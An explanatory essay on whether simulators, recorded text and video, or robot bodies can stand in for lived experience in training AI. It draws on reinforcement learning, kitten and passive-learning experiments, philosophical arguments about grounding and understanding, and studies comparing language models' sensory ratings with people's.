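# Can simulated experience or a robot body replace lived experience in training AI?

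## What experience gives a learner

People learn most of what they know about the physical world by living in it. A child pushes a cup, watches it fall, hears it break and remembers what happened. The artificial intelligence (AI) systems that became familiar in the 2020s learned differently. A chatbot runs on a large language model. This is a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. The examples are mostly human writing, and the basic training task is to predict what comes next in a text. The writing includes many descriptions of cups, but the model has no experience of handling them.

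Engineers who want machines to work in kitchens, warehouses and streets have looked for replacements for lived experience. They use records of what people wrote, filmed and did, programs that compute how objects move, neural networks that predict what a camera will see next, and robot bodies. Researchers still disagree about whether any of these can give a machine the competence that living gives a person, and part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Lived experience means a continuous stream of sensing, acting and meeting real consequences that the learner itself undergoes. Embodiment is a narrower term that means having a physical body whose sensors and motors connect the learner to the world. For example, a factory arm that repeats one fixed movement all day has a body but learns nothing from it.

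Moravec's paradox lies behind this dispute. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, but are very hard to give the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. "Robots are klutzes," the engineer Ken Goldberg says in Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot*. Robots have trouble picking up a chess piece, even though computers can beat grandmasters at the game. The paradox is an observation about decades of engineering, so better robots could make it obsolete. But the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a reason to take it seriously, which is that people are least aware of the skills that run below conscious attention. For example, people don't write down how to hold a cup level because they can't fully explain how they do it.

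### Carrying a full cup

A child learning to carry a full cup of tea from the kitchen to the table sees the surface, feels the weight and the heat, and takes a step. The surface tilts. She slows down too late, and some of the tea spills over her hand.

The usual formal description of this comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on learning by trial and error, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It cuts the walk into time steps. At step $t$ the learner, or agent, receives the state of its surroundings $S_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The whole walk is then a chain:

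$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \ldots$

For the cup, the reward might be +1 when it arrives and −1 for a spill, perhaps with a small penalty for jerky movement, as in the chapter's example of a robot arm that picks up and places objects. The agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, $G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_T$, where $T$ is the last step. The sum matters because consequences arrive late. A hasty step at the kitchen door starts the tea sloshing, and it may spill three steps later, when the child is walking well.

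The function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ describes everything about the tea that matters to the task. It gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the present state and action. The child never sees this function, only samples from it. She doesn't see the full state either. In the formal theory, a state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, but a single glance at the tea doesn't show which way the liquid is swinging. A real learner gets only an observation and has to use memory to fill in the rest.

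A policy is the rule a learner uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In modern systems, it is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error to increase the reward.

In the chapter's scheme, the learner's body is part of the environment. The environment includes anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, such as a robot's motors or a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The agent is only the part that chooses actions. If this description of learning is right, a body matters for the signals that pass through it, and another source of the same signals would work as well. However, according to the textbook, three signals (actions, states and rewards) may not be enough to represent every learning problem of this kind usefully.

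Learning from experience without a body clearly works in at least one domain, mathematics. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs made by humans and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using proof-checking software. The paper counts this as experience, and there seems to be little reason not to, because the software actually determines whether a formal proof is valid, which is the feedback the learner needs. A simulation of tea, by contrast, can only approximate how tea moves, so the value of practicing in it depends on how good the approximation is.

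### What text, video, simulators and robots supply

The child with the cup gets several things at once, though a learner can have some of them without the others. She gets sensory data. She sees and feels the effects of her own actions. She has something at stake, since she could scald her hand. Her experience is continuous, so today's walk builds on last week's and will help her carry a tray of glasses next year. And carrying the cup feels like something to her.

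Simulators and robot bodies each provide a different mix of what a learner gets from lived experience. A physics simulator is a program that uses written equations to compute how bodies move and collide. A robot can act under its own policy, or a person can steer it by remote control (teleoperation) while it records its sensor readings and movements.

| | Text | Video | Physics simulator | Robot |
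|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory data | Words about weight and heat | Sight and sound, no weight or heat | Computed images and forces | Cameras and joint sensors, sometimes touch |
| Effects of one's own actions | None; reports of other people's | None; pictures of other people's | Yes, inside the program | Yes, when its own policy is in control |
| Stakes | None for the reader | None for the watcher | A number; the floor stays dry | Real spills and broken cups |
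| Continuity | Separate documents | Separate clips | Usually short runs, then a reset | Possible, though training often splits into trials |
| What it feels like | A description | A face, at most | No evidence of any | Unknown |

Text and video do poorly in the second row, the one Sutton cares about most. In his slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton defines sensorimotor experience as "the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world". By that definition, a library or film archive holds other people's experience, which engineers have turned into training data. That data may still be very useful.

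Imitation learning uses records of that kind to train a policy to reproduce the actions of a person or another robot. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a person steering two robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass. The recording pairs the camera images and the robot's state at each moment with the movement that followed. During training, the network receives the images and state and predicts the movement, and the training process adjusts the network's settings according to the error. Unlike most video, such a recording contains actions, and they are ones this particular robot can perform. But the person steering often can't feel the object, so the recordings are weakest for tasks that depend most on the fingers. There was also never a ready-made stock of such recordings comparable in size to the text on the internet.

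A world model is something between a record and a simulator. It is a neural network trained to predict what the learner will observe next, given the past and an action. The network learns regularities, such as how tea behaves, from data, so nobody has to write equations for them. A policy can then try an action in the model's predictions before taking it in a real kitchen.

The table oversimplifies stakes. Silver and Sutton object that human experts usually score a language model's output before it has had any consequences. They want "grounded" rewards, which are based on measuring what the action did. For example, someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted, instead of an expert judging the recipe. In the case of the cup, this is the difference between marking a plan for crossing the room and checking whether the carpet is wet. A simulator falls between the two because actions have consequences,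 but only inside the program. A −1 in a computer can serve the same purpose as a scald in adjusting a policy, but it doesn't follow that anything matters to the learner. The same doubt applies to a robot that breaks real cups.

The contrast with people is sharper when it comes to continuity. Silver and Sutton note that little or nothing carries over between typical exchanges with a language model, whereas an animal lives in one stream of experience for years. The neuroscientist Takaki Komiyama, interviewed in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), adds that specialised AI agents tend to lose the ability to do an old task when they learn a new one, a problem brains are good at avoiding. Neither problem is specifically about lacking a body. Software could in principle have a great deal of continuity, while a robot has no more than a chatbot if engineers freeze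 its policy on delivery.

### Why acting may teach what watching does not

Suppose someone films 200 trips across a kitchen, half of them with full cups and half with half-full ones. People slow down when a cup is full. Invented numbers show what this can do to the data:

| | Slow walkers | Fast walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Full cup | 18 spills in 90 trips | 5 spills in 10 trips |
| Half-full cup | 0 spills in 10 trips | 3 spills in 90 trips |
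| All trips | 18 spills in 100 | 8 spills in 100 |

Walking slowly makes a spill less likely whether or not the cup is full, but slow walkers spill more than twice as often overall because they are the ones carrying full cups. Someone who watches them without noting how full the cups are will wrongly conclude that walking slowly causes spills. A child who fills her own cup to the brim and tries both speeds learns that walking slowly is safer, because she set the speed herself and nothing else about the situation determined it. Statisticians call this kind of deliberate change an intervention, and it is the standard way to tell a cause from a correlation.

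A film of someone carrying tea shows the level of the tea, so a good enough learner could compare trips with similar levels. It could also watch somebody else's experiment. But it cannot correct for anything the camera missed, such as the carrier's grip or decision to be careful, and it cannot arrange a trip that nobody filmed.

In the best-known experiment on the question, in 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that each pair spent in a small, lit carousel. One kitten walked while the other rode in a gondola that a linkage moved in step with it. Both got much the same view, but only the walking kitten's movements produced it. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop,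 while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

How far this result generalises is much less clear than its fame suggests. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews the later work, some of which strengthened the result. When experimenters let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding, the animals later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second, which rules out general timidity as the cause of the failure. Adults wearing prisms that shifted their view learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also didn't adapt when they drove the wheelchair themselves, so control over the movement was not enough. The practice had to involve the skill under test.

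Other laboratories struggled to repeat these findings. Several found no difference between active and passive movement in people, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. The strongest challenge came from Richard Walk and colleagues, who gave passive kittens something to hold their attention. Some watched toy cars race round a track, and others could start their own cart by lifting their heads. These kittens handled the cliff correctly, though they had never walked in the light. Walk's group concluded that earlier passive kittens had failed for lack of attention. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, reply that Walk's kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they were hardly passive.

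Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to build a cleaner test with people. They blindfolded 35 pairs of volunteers and gave each person a device that turned distance into vibration. Both devices were fixed to the same sliding bar, so when one person moved the bar, the other's hand moved with it. Both had to say which of two objects was wider. The results did not support the idea that perceiving depends on being the one who moves, though several participants said afterwards that they had used tricks other than spatial perception. The experiment also tested adults on a small task, whereas the kittens were learning the basic link between sight and leg movement. As I read this literature, moving for oneself seems to be a very good way to get informative data, but nobody has shown that it is the only way.

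Machines allow a stricter comparison, because two programs can receive exactly the same data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) recreated the carousel experiment in software. Two agents learned Atari video games, each using a network that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each possible action. Only the active agent played during training, and both learned from the same batches of its play in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. On average, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three quarters of the situations that came up.

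This happens because a competent active agent rarely makes bad moves, so its records contain few examples of how badly they end. The passive network has to guess the value of those moves, and sometimes guesses too high. An active agent with the same mistaken estimate would try the move, lose points and correct itself, but the passive one can't. Even a copy of a trained agent, with identical settings, got rapidly worse in all but the easiest games when it went on learning only from the original's play. When the active agent acted more randomly, its passive partner did substantially better by comparison, and a larger store of past play helped somewhat. So part of the problem with learning by watching is that the recordings contain few mistakes, just as ten thousand recordings of people carrying tea competently would show very few cups tilted at forty degrees. These were game-playing networks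 from 2021, and the effect may differ in size in other systems.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who disagree about whether simulation or a robot body can replace lived experience often have different standards for what counts as a replacement. An engineer usually wants equal performance, meaning that the machine gets a cup of tea to the table as reliably as a person does, even with an unfamiliar cup in an unfamiliar kitchen. A philosopher may want equal understanding, so that the machine grasps why the tea spills and what "full" means. This standard leads to the old argument over grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing it is about. Someone else may want equal felt experience, including the warmth of the cup and the slight alarm as it tips.

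Success at one does not establish the others. For example, the cliff test measured what the kittens' legs did. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the passive kittens may have seen exactly what the active ones saw and lacked only the link from sight to movement. A robot's behaviour would leave at least as much uncertainty about what it sees.

Specialists are divided in the same way. Two of the neuroscientists whom the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interviewed gave opinions on the question, though neither offered a test. Matthew Whiteway thinks AI is missing embodiment and expects that robot bodies would help networks understand their surroundings. Part of Juan Alvaro Gallego believes human-like general intelligence needs a body, but he also suspects that a sufficiently realistic digital world, with goals to pursue in it, might be enough.

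Most of the engineering evidence concerns only performance. Researchers count cups delivered, falls avoided and games won, and they compare a policy's score in simulation with its score on a real robot, which is often lower (the "reality gap"). Understanding is harder to measure because any test of it also tests performance, but if a robot succeeded with a wide enough range of unfamiliar cups, liquids and floors, rote learning would be an unlikely explanation. There is no agreed way to measure felt experience.

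## Whether understanding requires a body

Philosophers were arguing about machines and bodies decades ago, mostly about understanding rather than performance. Specialists still disagree. In a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the sceptics' arguments imply that a robot would do better than a chatbot, but the most famous one implies that it wouldn't.

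### Skill before rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence needs a sense of what is relevant, and that this sense comes from having a body, not from rules. Programs of that time applied written rules to written facts. Someone carrying tea across a kitchen steps round the cat and ignores the pattern on the tiles. To do the same, such a program would need a rule that picks out the cat as relevant, then another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from a neutral list of facts. Their bodily needs and practised habits make the cat look like something to step round.

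Dreyfus's argument against hand-written rules held up well. Engineers largely gave up such rules, and a neural network picks up a sense of relevance from examples without anyone stating it. But in 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart pointed out that any finite set of examples fits many generalisations, and a network may settle on one that no person would choose. They thought a network would require something like human needs and a human body to generalise as people do.

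The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He suggests that a huge amount of text may already give a language model much of the background Dreyfus had in mind, and he cites work that adapted such models for bodily action with only brief further training. He grants that a model trained on text alone has no bodily know-how. That is a large concession in the case of tea, given Minsky's point about skills we use without conscious attention.

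The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from similar ideas that researchers should build robots first and let intelligence develop from them. He reasoned that sensing and moving took most of evolutionary history, so writing and mathematics, which came very late, are probably the easy part for a creature that can already move around. He also thought a robot could do without an internal map, because it can always look at the world itself. His laboratory built robots by layering simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, without a central plan. One of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Brooks concluded that intelligence must have a body, as Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025) recount in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*.

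Engineering then reversed the evolutionary order, in which movement came before language. Language models write fluently without ever having moved through the physical world, so fluent language evidently doesn't require learning to move first. How long an ability took to evolve is also a poor guide to its difficulty, since evolution wasn't directed toward abilities such as mathematics.

Brooks may still be right about physical competence. Sandini and colleagues defend a version of his view. They complain that most current robot AI treats the body as input and output devices attached to a reasoning machine, and they consider it hopeless to sample the nearly infinite combinations of places, tasks and actions that a general robot will meet. They would rather build "baby" robots that gather first-person experience alongside human companions. However, a network that generalises well doesn't need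 a sample of every combination, so their case depends on how far networks generalise. Sandini and colleagues think both approaches are decades away from use.

### Words that lead only to other words

A chatbot may also lack any link between its words and the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If someone who knew no language tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, they would find every unknown word defined by more unknown words, and could never connect any of them to a real thing, such as a horse. Harnad argued that a program that manipulates symbols by their shapes is in the same position. Its meaningless symbols can't give each other meaning, so any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it.

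Harnad thought machines could ground their symbols by tying some basic ones to sensory records of how things look, and to learned detectors for the features that separate one category from another. Other words could then build on these, as "zebra" builds on "horse" and "stripes". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this only connects one kind of internal state to another, without explaining how the sensory state comes to be about horses.

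The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in to answer. It has never seen anything the islanders talk about. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus has access only to the expressions, so in their view it cannot have learned that relation. They expected this to become apparent sooner or later, for example when an islander asks how to build a catapult for coconuts.

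Language models often give plausible answers to questions like that, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that the islanders may never detect. Bender and Koller had proposed a test that a text-only system would fail. Without that failure, the argument becomes the claim that two correspondents could give equally good answers forever while only one of them meant anything, and no conversation could show which. The octopus would still fail a narrower test, which Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. If it suddenly had to find a coconut among other objects, its skill with the word would not help.

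### A robot around the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle asked whether adding a body would help a computer understand. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People pass in strings of characters, and he follows the rules to pass other strings out. His answers look like a native speaker's to Chinese readers outside. He does everything a computer following those rules would do, but he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

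According to the robot reply, the Chinese room lacks contact with the world, and a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs would understand words as a child does. Searle answered that this concedes his main point, that running a program is not enough for understanding, because it adds something else. He also denied that the addition helps. If he were inside the robot, some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed back would move the limbs, but nobody would tell him so. He would follow the rules as before and have no idea what the robot was looking at.

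This closely describes a modern robot, since camera images reach its network as numbers and the network sends numbers to the motors. Critics object that Searle is only one component of the robot, and that his failure to understand is little evidence about the whole. Searle had already answered the same objection to the original room by saying that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Harnad argued in 1989 that this answer fails for the robot because sensing takes a physical device to turn light into signals, which no one can replace by memorising rules. A man who does only the computing therefore isn't doing everything the robot does.

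The exchange supports robot bodies less than people sometimes suppose. If Searle is right, a robot understands no more than a chatbot does, and a machine would need whatever causal powers let brains understand. If the man's ignorance is irrelevant inside the robot, it is also irrelevant inside the room, and the argument no longer shows that chatbots lack understanding. Harnad's point gives the robot an advantage only if sensing contributes to understanding, which is the question in dispute. Coelho Mollo and Millière set the Chinese room aside, partly because Searle never explains what understanding is.

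### Thinking without senses

Chalmers finds a common core in many of these criticisms and writes it as a short argument:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

One could dispute the claim that language models have no senses by counting text input as a sense, but Chalmers mainly attacks the claim that thought requires senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. A medieval precursor is Avicenna's floating man, who comes into existence fully formed in empty air, with his sight covered and his limbs held apart, and still knows that he exists. He isn't quite a pure thinker, because he still has the ability to see. So Chalmers starts with a machine that thinks only about arithmetic, which doesn't seem to require senses.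 The machine judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

Chalmers treats what people can coherently conceive as possible unless something specific prevents it, and then looks for obstacles. One possible obstacle is that every concept consists partly of sensory material. This is plausible for *red* but much less so for *two*, and even if it were true of all human concepts, it need not be true of other kinds of mind. A critic could reply that people were once able to conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, and that thought may also have a hidden nature that involves sensing. Chalmers admits this is possible but sees no convincing candidate in current science. He adds that a machine that met every other requirement for thinking would be doing something about as good as thinking.

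The pure thinker could not fully possess the concepts *red*, *painful*, *loud* or, arguably, *walking*, and it could not know how to ride a bicycle. Its picture of the world would consist mostly of structure, like a physics textbook without the photographs. Chalmers then gives it the ability to read and write, which makes it more like a chatbot. It could then also think about Barack Obama, because it would belong to a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

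I think the argument succeeds against the sweeping claim, but it applies to little of what happens in a kitchen, because the concepts Chalmers concedes include much of what carrying hot tea involves. Even if such a thinker is possible, nobody may be able to build one from scratch. Chalmers thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think.

### Meaning from relations or from history

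Piantadosi and Hill think that much of a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts, which would explain how text can carry meaning. A postage stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or, for intelligent ants, consist of a smell, so no list of existing stamps determines what the word means. Roughly, a stamp is what someone pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered, so the concept depends on *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. People also understand expressions that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine". On this view, a model that gets the relations between concepts right has a good part of their meaning, and researchers should look for that meaning in the model's internal states.

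Piantadosi and Hill compare text to the path of the moon. A physicist can work back from the path to the gravity that produced it, and it may likewise be possible to work back from text to the human concepts that produced it. The two also mention that, in the mathematics of changing systems, researchers can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a long record of a single quantity. A limited record can therefore preserve a complex structure, but text may still not preserve the relevant facts about tea. Piantadosi and Hill also accept that perception and agency like ours may lead to the richest understanding of language.

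Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that relations between words are enough to determine what the words refer to, because many different sets of relations are internally consistent. Suppose a system knows only that orange lies between red and yellow. That statement remains true if "red" and "yellow" are swapped, so it doesn't determine which word refers to the colour of blood. More facts rule out more swaps. But philosophers have known since the 1920s that any structure can be matched to the things in the world if there are enough of them, so something besides the relations has to connect the words to the actual world.

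*The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes five things that people call grounding and argues that the essential one is reference, the link between a representation and what it represents. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about a thing by standing in the right causal relation to it, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. This history makes error possible. A smoke alarm can go off wrongly because its function is to signal fire, whereas smoke carries information about fire but has no such function to fail at.

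Language models get their causal link through the people who wrote the text. Most people can likewise talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Coelho Mollo and Millière trace the history of selection to the later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness. Training reinforces answers that rank well, so the model acquires the function of getting facts right as well as predicting words.

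Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that the support for this theory of functions comes from animals, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. A language model only has to satisfy human raters, so it is connected to the world only through them. This resembles Silver and Sutton's complaint that raters judge an answer before it has had any consequences. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on people differs substantially from the biological case, but they still count an indirect link as a link. That seems reasonable for reference. But they don't claim that models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the fair question of why reference matters if it isn't evidence of understanding.

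Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training is what matters and that a body by itself adds little. If engineers connect a language model to a robot so that it translates spoken requests into commands, the model's words don't refer to anything new just because the robot can move. But some recent robot systems learn from images, joint positions and movements together, and they think that training preserves at least some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a result in the world.

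### Recorded lives and simulated tea

In the same work, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine replacing experience with records as completely as possible. Millions of people receive a brain implant at birth, the sensorigraph, which records everything they sense and every movement they make. Engineers then train a network to predict how the recordings continue. The recordings would include the weight and heat of every cup, which no film archive contains. But the network would still learn from people's contact with the world rather than its own, as a language model does, and the two philosophers conclude that the systems differ only in how much information about the world their data contain. The network might also share the weakness of the passive Atari players that Ostrovski and colleagues studied, since no recording shows where the network's own mistakes would lead.

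In a physics simulator, the learner's own actions have effects, but the tea is a computation. Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real digital objects with causal powers, and that a virtual calculator really calculates. Virtual tea is still not a drink, but on this view a policy trained in a simulator has interacted with something real. It is unclear whether the policy's internal states are about tea or only about the digital object.

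Coelho Mollo and Millière don't apply their two conditions to this case, but the conditions suggest an answer. Engineers base a simulator's equations on how real liquids behave, so the policy has an indirect causal link to tea, much as a reader does. The condition about selection history is harder to meet, because training kept whatever worked on the digital object. On a strict reading, the policy's states are about simulated sloshing until someone tests versions of the policy on a real robot and keeps the ones that don't spill. Simulated experience could then ground a robot's states, but only with some help from outside the simulator.

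It is less certain that history should matter at all. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by pure chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to go on writing his articles. Davidson held that Swampman recognises nobody, because it has never met anyone, and that its word "house" doesn't mean *house*, because it never learned the word. Many philosophers find this so implausible that they reject theories which make meaning depend on the past. Defenders answer that a theory of how evolved and trained minds work needn't cover a case this improbable.

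Both sides can accept that Swampman would carry a cup of tea exactly as well as Davidson did. So competence can't consist in having the right history, even if such a history is the only practical way to get it, and an engineer who wants performance can use any source that produces the right internal states. A more ordinary case is a manufacturer copying a trained network into a thousand new robots. These robots aren't quite Swampmen, because the copying preserves a causal chain back to the original training, but they can carry a cup without ever having held one.

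### What Mary learns

A copied network may perform well without anything feeling hot to it. The philosopher Frank Jackson separated performance from feeling in 1982 with the story of Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision there. When she goes out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out, though he later abandoned the argument.

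Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. She can now recognise red by looking, imagine it and remember it. Earl Conee objected that someone with no visual imagination would still know what red is like while staring at a tomato, even though she couldn't picture it afterwards. If so, knowing what an experience is like is not the same as having those abilities.

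If Nemirow and Lewis are right, descriptions of hot tea leave out a kind of skill, and a machine with a temperature sensor might learn at least part of it through practice. If they are wrong, there is a fact about scalding that no text, film or simulator run contains. Even then, a machine without this fact might carry the cup just as well. Chalmers suspects that a Mary who reasoned perfectly might not be able to answer any new question after leaving the room. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's correct answers about burns are no evidence that it has ever felt one.

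### People born without a sense or a limb

The claim that understanding a concept requires the matching sense can be tested, because some people are born without a sense or a limb. Early empiricist philosophers such as John Locke supposed that a person born blind could memorise facts about colour but not understand it. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

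That exception would be odd if blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, because sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to describe. Judging by the pattern of their answers, the blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. For example, they gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

In 2021 the laboratory studied what blind and sighted people know about the colours of objects. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars, since a car's colour doesn't affect its function. They also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations. So people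 can miss some of the facts about colour and still understand how it works, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke expected.

In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested a related theory, that people perceive others' actions efficiently by silently rehearsing them in their own motor system. They ran eight experiments with five people born with no arms or severely shortened ones. Despite some individual variation, these participants perceived, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as people with typical arms. They also shared a bias that researchers had taken as strong evidence of silent rehearsal, which is to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position unless that would put it in an awkward posture.

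Five people are enough to undermine a claim that arms are necessary, but these participants still had other bodily experience to learn from. People without arms can see and move the rest of their bodies. Blind people can draw on touch and internal sensations, which correlate with visual knowledge, as Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*. A text-only model lacks sight, touch, internal sensations and movement. The experiments also tested understanding, such as knowing where an arm will go next, which is different from being able to perform a physical task such as carrying tea.

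### A body on the inside

All these people also had a living body that got hungry and had to keep itself warm. Akila Kadambi and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC), the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Google DeepMind argue that AI lacks this internal side of embodiment as well. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that their argument starts from the signals that help the brain keep the body stable, which people also use to make decisions and interpret what others are doing. AI systems have nothing comparable, so the researchers expect them to reason less well about space, actions and social situations, and to give wrong answers confidently because errors have no consequences for them.

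Kadambi's example is a cluster of moving dots that traces a person walking. People recognise the walker at once, while AI systems may mistake the dots for a constellation. The difference is real, but the example doesn't show what causes it. Such displays may be rare in the training data, in which case adding bodily signals such as a heartbeat wouldn't obviously help.

The researchers want AI systems to simulate the regulating role of internal states, which they think doesn't require copying human biology. For instance, a system could keep track of its uncertainty and limited resources, and put off an answer or look for more information when it is unsure. If that is enough, AI lacks only a control mechanism, which software could have without a body. Searle would presumably object that simulating a need doesn't produce a real one.

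Kadambi and her colleagues also expect internal costs to make AI safer, since the need to survive and stay stable restrains animals from taking risks. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because hunger makes animals steal food as well as act carefully. A machine's behaviour would depend on which needs its designers gave it and how it could satisfy them.

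## What models learn from text and recorded video

A language model learns from text written by people with bodies. They burned their tongues and dropped things, and those experiences influenced which words they put together. Similarly, video of a kitchen records how liquids and hands move. A network that gets good at predicting such text or video can therefore pick up facts about the physical world without having a body. Researchers can partly measure which facts it learns.

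### Working out that a drink is hot

In an invented example, half the drinks in a large body of text are hot and half are cold. The words "blew on it" appear in 4% of sentences about hot drinks and 0.1% of sentences about cold ones. When someone spills a drink on their hand, the text mentions a burn 30% of the time if the drink is hot and 1% of the time if it is cold.

The text now mentions salep, a drink the network has never come across, and somebody blows on it. The network has no thermometer, but the best available guess follows from Bayes's rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence:

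$P(\text{hot} \mid \text{blew}) = \dfrac{0.5 \times 0.04}{0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.001} \approx 0.976$

If the salep then lands on someone's hand, the chance that the text mentions a burn is $0.976 \times 0.30 + 0.024 \times 0.01$, or about 29%. Without the blowing, it would be 15.5%. A network that tracks something like "hot" for each drink will make smaller prediction errors than one that doesn't, so training favours it, even if nobody writes that salep is hot. A real network doesn't store this formula, and whatever it uses to track "hot" may be spread across a huge number of settings.

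The method works only for what gets recorded. People often mention that tea is hot but almost never mention how hard they squeeze a paper cup. If this account is right, models trained on text should do well on the features of objects that people talk about and worse on the movements people make without thinking.

### Comparing models' ratings with people's

Psychologists have collected ratings that make this testable. They ask people, for instance, how strongly they experience "flower" by smelling it, or through movements of the torso. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put such questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They compared the models' answers for about 4,442 words with two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and one from 3,500.

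The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as the people. ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body to experience anything with, so they changed one phrase to ask how much "human beings" experience each word.

The ratings fall into three groups. Seven features, such as pleasantness, excitement, size and how easy something is to imagine, don't ask about any particular sense. Six concern the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concern movements of different body parts. As a yardstick, Xu and colleagues used how well one person's ratings agree with another's. They then counted the comparisons in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less well than people agree with each other:

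| | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory features | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Finding no evidence of a difference is a weak standard, and it is easier to meet with less data. The human baseline used only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement, compared with 22,730 for each non-sensory feature. This should have made the standard easier for the models to meet on senses and movement, so their poor results there are more convincing than the counts alone suggest.

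Xu and colleagues also compared how the ratings arrange words relative to each other. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, but people's ratings as a whole put "pasta" closer to "noodles". The OpenAI models' arrangements matched people's most closely on non-sensory features, slightly less on the senses and much less on movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was.

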